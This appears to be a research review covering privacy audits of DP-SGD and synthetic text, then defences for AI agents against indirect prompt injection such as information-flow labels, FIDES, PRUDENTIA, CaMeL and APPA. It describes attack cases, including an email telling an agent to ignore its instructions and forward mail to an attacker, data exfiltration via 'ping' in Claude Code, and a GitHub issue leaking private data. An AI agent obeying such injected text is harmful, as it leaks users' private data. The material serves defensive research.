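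Pradhan and colleagues tested whether attackers could exploit the difference. In the main experiment, they used DP-SGD to train only the final layer of an image classifier on 500 pictures. They trained 2,500 copies, half with a target record and half with a canary in its place, and repeated the whole test three times. The attacker had to tell from the finished model which of the two records was in its training data.

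For the strongest canaries, the team directly inserted two opposite training signals, each as large as DP-SGD allowed, instead of using real records. The leakage they measured exceeded the add/remove limit but stayed consistent with the substitute limit. Leakage could also exceed the add/remove limit with specially chosen pictures and labels, especially when the model saw the canary often. A text classifier gave similar results.

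When the team trained a different model from scratch, ordinary records used as canaries no longer exceeded the add/remove limit, though the inserted signals still produced strong results. All the experiments used classifiers, so they don't show how much a text-generating model would leak in this way. The results don't contradict the add/remove guarantee, which concerns whether a record was in the training data. Its epsilon doesn't measure how well a diagnosis or another detail of a known person's record is protected.

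### Leaks through synthetic text

An organisation that decides not to release its private text, or even a model trained on it, can use the model to generate synthetic text and release only that. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker could still detect individual training records.

They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open language model, on either 43,296 film-review excerpts or 120,000 news articles. They prepared 1,000 canaries and gave each a 50% chance of being put in the training data 12 times. The model then generated as many synthetic texts as there were real ones.

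The best attack counted pairs of neighbouring words in the synthetic text and used the counts to calculate how likely each canary's wording was. It then compared the result with those from four reference models, two of which had trained on that canary. The table shows how often an included canary scored higher than an excluded one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Canary and dataset | Attacker can query the model | Attacker sees only synthetic text |
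|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary text, film reviews | 0.911 | 0.741 |
| Ordinary text, news | 0.993 | 0.676 |
| Unusual text, film reviews | 0.999 | 0.620 |
| Unusual text, news | 0.996 | 0.654 |

Synthetic text therefore leaked information about which records were in the training data, but much less than the model did. The team had to repeat an unusual canary 8 to 16 times as often to make it as detectable from the synthetic text as from the model.

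Privacy testers normally use strange canaries because models memorise them well. Meeus and colleagues found that such canaries work badly for testing synthetic text. A model asked for a positive film review is unlikely to produce a string of odd words, even if it has memorised that string. As canaries became closer to random text, attacks on the model improved, while attacks on the synthetic text got closer to random guessing. A test with standard canaries could therefore make a synthetic dataset look safer than it is.

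The team's solution was a canary with an ordinary beginning and a strange ending. The ordinary beginning makes the model more likely to start generating similar text, and the strange ending is easier to memorise. On film reviews, with 16 repetitions, canaries with 30 ordinary words at the start scored 0.760, compared with 0.673 for fully generated canaries and 0.741 for real text. The benefit was less consistent on news, where a ten-word ordinary beginning did worse than none.

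Very little of the leakage was direct copying. Even for the most exposed film-review canary, the longest match in the synthetic text was 52 of its 296 characters. The attack relied mostly on small changes to which words appeared together, so a filter that removes copied sentences probably wouldn't stop it.

The attacker in these tests had a lot of help, including the rest of the private dataset and full details of the training process. Few real attackers would know that much, and most private records don't appear 12 times. The results show that synthetic text can reveal private information, but they don't measure how often an outsider could identify a particular person's record.

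## How does the recent work protect AI agents from prompt injection?

Costa and colleagues introduce indirect prompt injection with an example. A user asks an AI agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to their manager. One of the emails comes from an attacker and contains a line telling the agent to ignore its instructions and forward the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. If the agent obeys, it leaks private mail, even though the attacker never broke into an account.

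Prompt injection works because a language model receives all its input, including the user's request and the attacker's email, as one stream of text. The model has to distinguish instructions from text it should only summarise.

Most defences try to improve that judgement by training models to ignore instructions in documents or by adding filters that look for suspicious text. Costa and colleagues argue that such defences lower the risk but offer no guarantees, so critical uses, such as banking and medicine, need rules that ordinary software enforces outside the model. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) supports this argument by citing a 2025 study by Milad Nasr and others. Nasr's team defeated one combination of trained defences with a 100% success rate and got past twelve other defences about as easily.

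Many products instead ask the user to approve each risky action, but people who see many requests tend to stop reading them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless.

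Zanella-Béguelin sets out this position in papers with seven or more co-authors, so it is better read as the group's view than as a personal one.

### Labels and checks

The group's alternative is information-flow control, which computer scientists have studied since the 1970s. It has three steps.

1. **Label the data.** Every piece of data gets a label for trust and a label for confidentiality. An email from a stranger is untrusted, for example, and its confidentiality label lists the people who may read it.
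2. **Combine the labels.** Anything the agent produces takes the strictest combination of the labels on its sources. If one source is untrusted, so is the result. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both.
3. **Check before acting.** Before each tool call, a program called a policy engine compares the labels with the rules for that tool. It then allows the call, blocks it or asks the user.

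The policy engine relies mainly on two rules. The first allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to take it. The second allows the agent to send data only to people who are allowed to read it. Forwarding the mailbox message to the attacker would break both rules, so the engine would block it even if the attacker had completely fooled the model.

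The second rule also prevents accidental leaks. In an example from Microsoft, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has emailed to ask about them. Once the agent has read both emails, Alex is the only person on both reader lists, so the agent can't reply to Marco on its own.

In the group's tests, tools that send data have to satisfy only one of the two rules. So a user can deliberately share a confidential file with someone new, but an injected instruction can't cause the same disclosure.

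Costa and colleagues define the resulting guarantee, explicit secrecy, by comparing two runs, much as the definition of differential privacy does. The runs start with the same public data but different secrets. If the agent takes the same steps in both, everything it writes to public places must also be the same. This rules out copying a secret into a public message, but the agent's choice of steps can still reveal information about the secret. If an agent books a lawyer only when a confidential memo mentions a lawsuit, anyone who sees the booking can infer that the memo mentions one. Preventing this too would mean banning almost every publicly visible action after the agent reads a secret, which the team considered too restrictive.

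### When one email taints everything

The agent has to read the emails to summarise them, and if even one is untrusted, simple labelling marks everything the agent does afterwards as untrusted. The policy engine then blocks the user's own request along with the attacker's.

In *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (2024), Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues tried to keep only the labels of sources that mattered to the answer. For example, an agent looking up the population of New York might find 8.4 million on a trusted site and "around 8 million" on an untrusted one. The trusted page is enough to answer the question, so the answer doesn't need the untrusted label.

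Their method first runs the model on all the sources, then measures how likely the model would have been to give the same answer from only the sources with less restrictive labels. If the answer remains almost as likely, the method discards the other sources, runs the model again and returns the new answer with the less restrictive label.

The second run makes the method safe. An attacker might trick the system into misjudging which sources mattered, which can make the answer worse. The label is still correct, because the final answer comes only from sources that the label covers.

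The team tested the method on Llama-2, a model family from 2023. On pairs of news articles, the smaller model found the better label in 57% of the cases where one existed, and the larger model in 39%. The method also can't help when the agent needs the untrusted source, for example to summarise a stranger's email.

### FIDES: hiding untrusted text from the agent

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues presented in May 2025, handles that case by keeping untrusted text away from the model that makes the decisions. It builds on the Dual LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. The email task would run as follows.

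1. The main model calls the tool that reads emails. FIDES stores the untrusted text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
2. The main model asks a second, isolated model to summarise the contents of that variable. The isolated model has no tools, so an instruction in the emails can't make it send anything. FIDES stores the summary in another variable.
3. The main model calls the tool that sends messages, with the manager as the recipient and the second variable as the text. FIDES fills in the summary.

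The main model chose the action and the recipient without seeing the attacker's words, so the call satisfies the first rule. The attacker can still affect the summary, for example by making the isolated model return an empty one. A stricter rule that also required the message text to be trusted would block this task.

Some tasks depend on what the untrusted text says. For example, a user may want the agent to create a calendar entry whenever an email requests a meeting. FIDES can have the isolated model check for a request, restrict its answer to yes or no, and record that restriction in the label. A policy may then let the agent act on the answer, because an attacker can do much less with one bit than with a paragraph. If the main model needs the full text, it can open the variable that holds it, but FIDES then treats the model's later actions as untrusted.

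The team tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes against FIDES, but the team rejected them after manual review. In such cases, the benchmark had counted a blocked action as a success, or the attacker had achieved something the policies allowed.

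The team labelled a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. The result therefore shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but gives little evidence of how easily a company could label its own data correctly.

The checks also prevented many legitimate tasks. The table shows the percentage of user tasks that GPT-4o completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
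|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Under the same checks, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent on average, and 16 points more with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. It did worse on travel tasks, where the rules rarely blocked the basic agent and GPT-4o often misused the variables. Some of its failures were intended, because several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is what an attacker would want it to do.

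With the checks off, the extra machinery alone lowered FIDES's score by 6.3 points compared with the basic agent when both used o1, and by 23.7 points when both used GPT-4o. Better models seem to handle the variables much more reliably.

### PRUDENTIA: planning around the rules

FIDES doesn't give the model the rules, so the model may open a variable it didn't need to read, and the policy engine may then block its next step. PRUDENTIA, which Kolluri and colleagues built on top of FIDES and released in February 2026, gives the model the rules for each tool and the label of its own context. Before opening a variable, the model has to explain why it needs the contents and which tools it plans to use next. The policy engine still enforces the rules if the model plans badly, though a bad plan can waste time.

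PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which marks it as trusted. Suppose a harmless email contains a to-do list with ten items, each requiring a consequential action. The user would normally have to approve each action, but if they endorse the email first, the agent can complete all ten without asking again. Endorsing an email is riskier than approving any one action, because a user who endorses a malicious email has approved whatever actions it requests.

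Kolluri and colleagues also argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to secure agents. An unprotected agent may complete more tasks in a benchmark, but in a real product it would keep stopping to ask for permission. They therefore measured how many AgentDojo tasks each agent could complete without human approval. The basic agent needs approval for every consequential action, while the other two need it only when a call fails the policy check.

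| Model | Basic | FIDES | PRUDENTIA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 50.3% | 42.5% |
| o3-mini | 24.3% | 50.1% | 59.1% |
| o4-mini | 32.8% | 53.2% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 57.1% | 72.7% |

All four models are from OpenAI, which has since replaced them with newer ones. PRUDENTIA did worse than FIDES with GPT-4o, the only one of the four that isn't a reasoning model. Its lead over FIDES was largest with GPT-5, where it also reduced the total number of approvals in completed tasks from about 41 to 7.

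Because of its planning, PRUDENTIA with GPT-4o cost roughly four to ten times as much per task as a basic agent with the same policy checks, though still less than seven US cents. The team hadn't tried to reduce the cost.

The second benchmark, WASP, tests agents that use a web browser on simulated copies of GitLab and Reddit. Attackers diverted the basic agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the site and the model (GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini or o4-mini). They never diverted PRUDENTIA, which needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the basic agent in every setting. But the user tasks were only to comment on a post or upvote it, which an agent can do without reading any untrusted text. FIDES gets similar results on these tasks.

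### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee holds only if the user, the tools, the labels and the policies can be trusted. It does not cover an attacker who tampers with a tool's description, or a mistake the model makes without being attacked. If the user asks the agent to write to one Anna and it picks another, the message can go to the wrong person even though every label is correct. Kolluri and colleagues say that information-flow control can replace human approval as a defence against attackers, but not where people need to catch errors or meet legal requirements.

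*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and elsewhere, supports the general approach and goes further by treating the model itself as untrusted. It also explains that the approach is hard to carry out because nobody has a reliable way to trace which inputs influenced a model's output, so labels accumulate until almost everything is restricted. One remedy it suggests is to remove inputs and measure the effect on the agent's actions, which is close to what Siddiqui and colleagues did.

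The same paper describes a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that shows why every way data can leave a system needs a check. The agent asked for approval before running many network commands, but not before running "ping", which tests whether another computer is reachable. An attacker could inject an instruction that made the agent send out secrets using ping.

### CaMeL and later proposals

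Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues had published a similar defence, CaMeL, in March 2025. In CaMeL, a model writes the plan as a program, and an interpreter runs it while enforcing the policies. CaMeL makes the same assumptions about trust as FIDES and keeps untrusted data away from the planning model. According to Kolluri and colleagues, the main difference is that a CaMeL plan can't depend on what the tools return. FIDES can read a to-do list and decide what to do next based on its contents, although it may then need approval for each action.

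In *APPA*, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) criticise standard label tracking because an agent that reads untrusted data stays restricted for the rest of its task. Their system can start a temporary copy of the agent that reads the data and returns only an answer in a fixed format, while the original agent keeps its permissions. When the policy engine blocks an action, APPA also searches for approved ways to make it acceptable, such as removing personal details first. The team observed no successful attacks in 1,320 protected test runs. An attacker can still make the copy return a false answer in the right format, as with a yes-or-no answer in FIDES.

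They also point out a gap in checks that consider only what an agent has already read. If a tool reads a confidential ledger and emails it in one step, the call passes because the agent hasn't seen the ledger when the check runs. APPA avoids this by calculating in advance which labels the call would add.

Others have taken up the idea of letting an agent plan around its restrictions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a November 2026 survey by Zhou and Zhang, lists PRUDENTIA among the methods that link an agent's permissions to its plan. Parkinson and colleagues propose lending an agent extra permissions for short periods, with a penalty that the agent can see and try to reduce. They call combining this with information-flow defences "a natural next step", but haven't yet tested their proposal.

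### Use in Microsoft products

In May 2026, Microsoft released FIDES as part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026). Microsoft calls it experimental, and developers have to switch it on. If they forget to label a tool's results, the software treats those results as trusted and public, which can remove the protection. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled data should count as untrusted instead.

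Microsoft's June article on information-flow control describes two more trials, both with GitHub, which the company owns. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, can now track labels and enforce policies for some tools. GitHub's server for connecting agents to its service can attach labels to the data it returns. Both features are off by default.

They address an attack that researchers had demonstrated about a year earlier. An attacker posts a request in a public GitHub project, asking for information from a private one. An agent with access to both reads the request, fetches the private data and posts it publicly. Labels mark the agent's context as both untrusted and private, so the policy engine stops the agent from posting publicly.

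GitHub's server labels everything in a private project as trusted, so if someone copied an injected instruction into one, the server would label it trusted too. Microsoft plans to propose adding labels to the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, so that other companies' software could exchange these labels.
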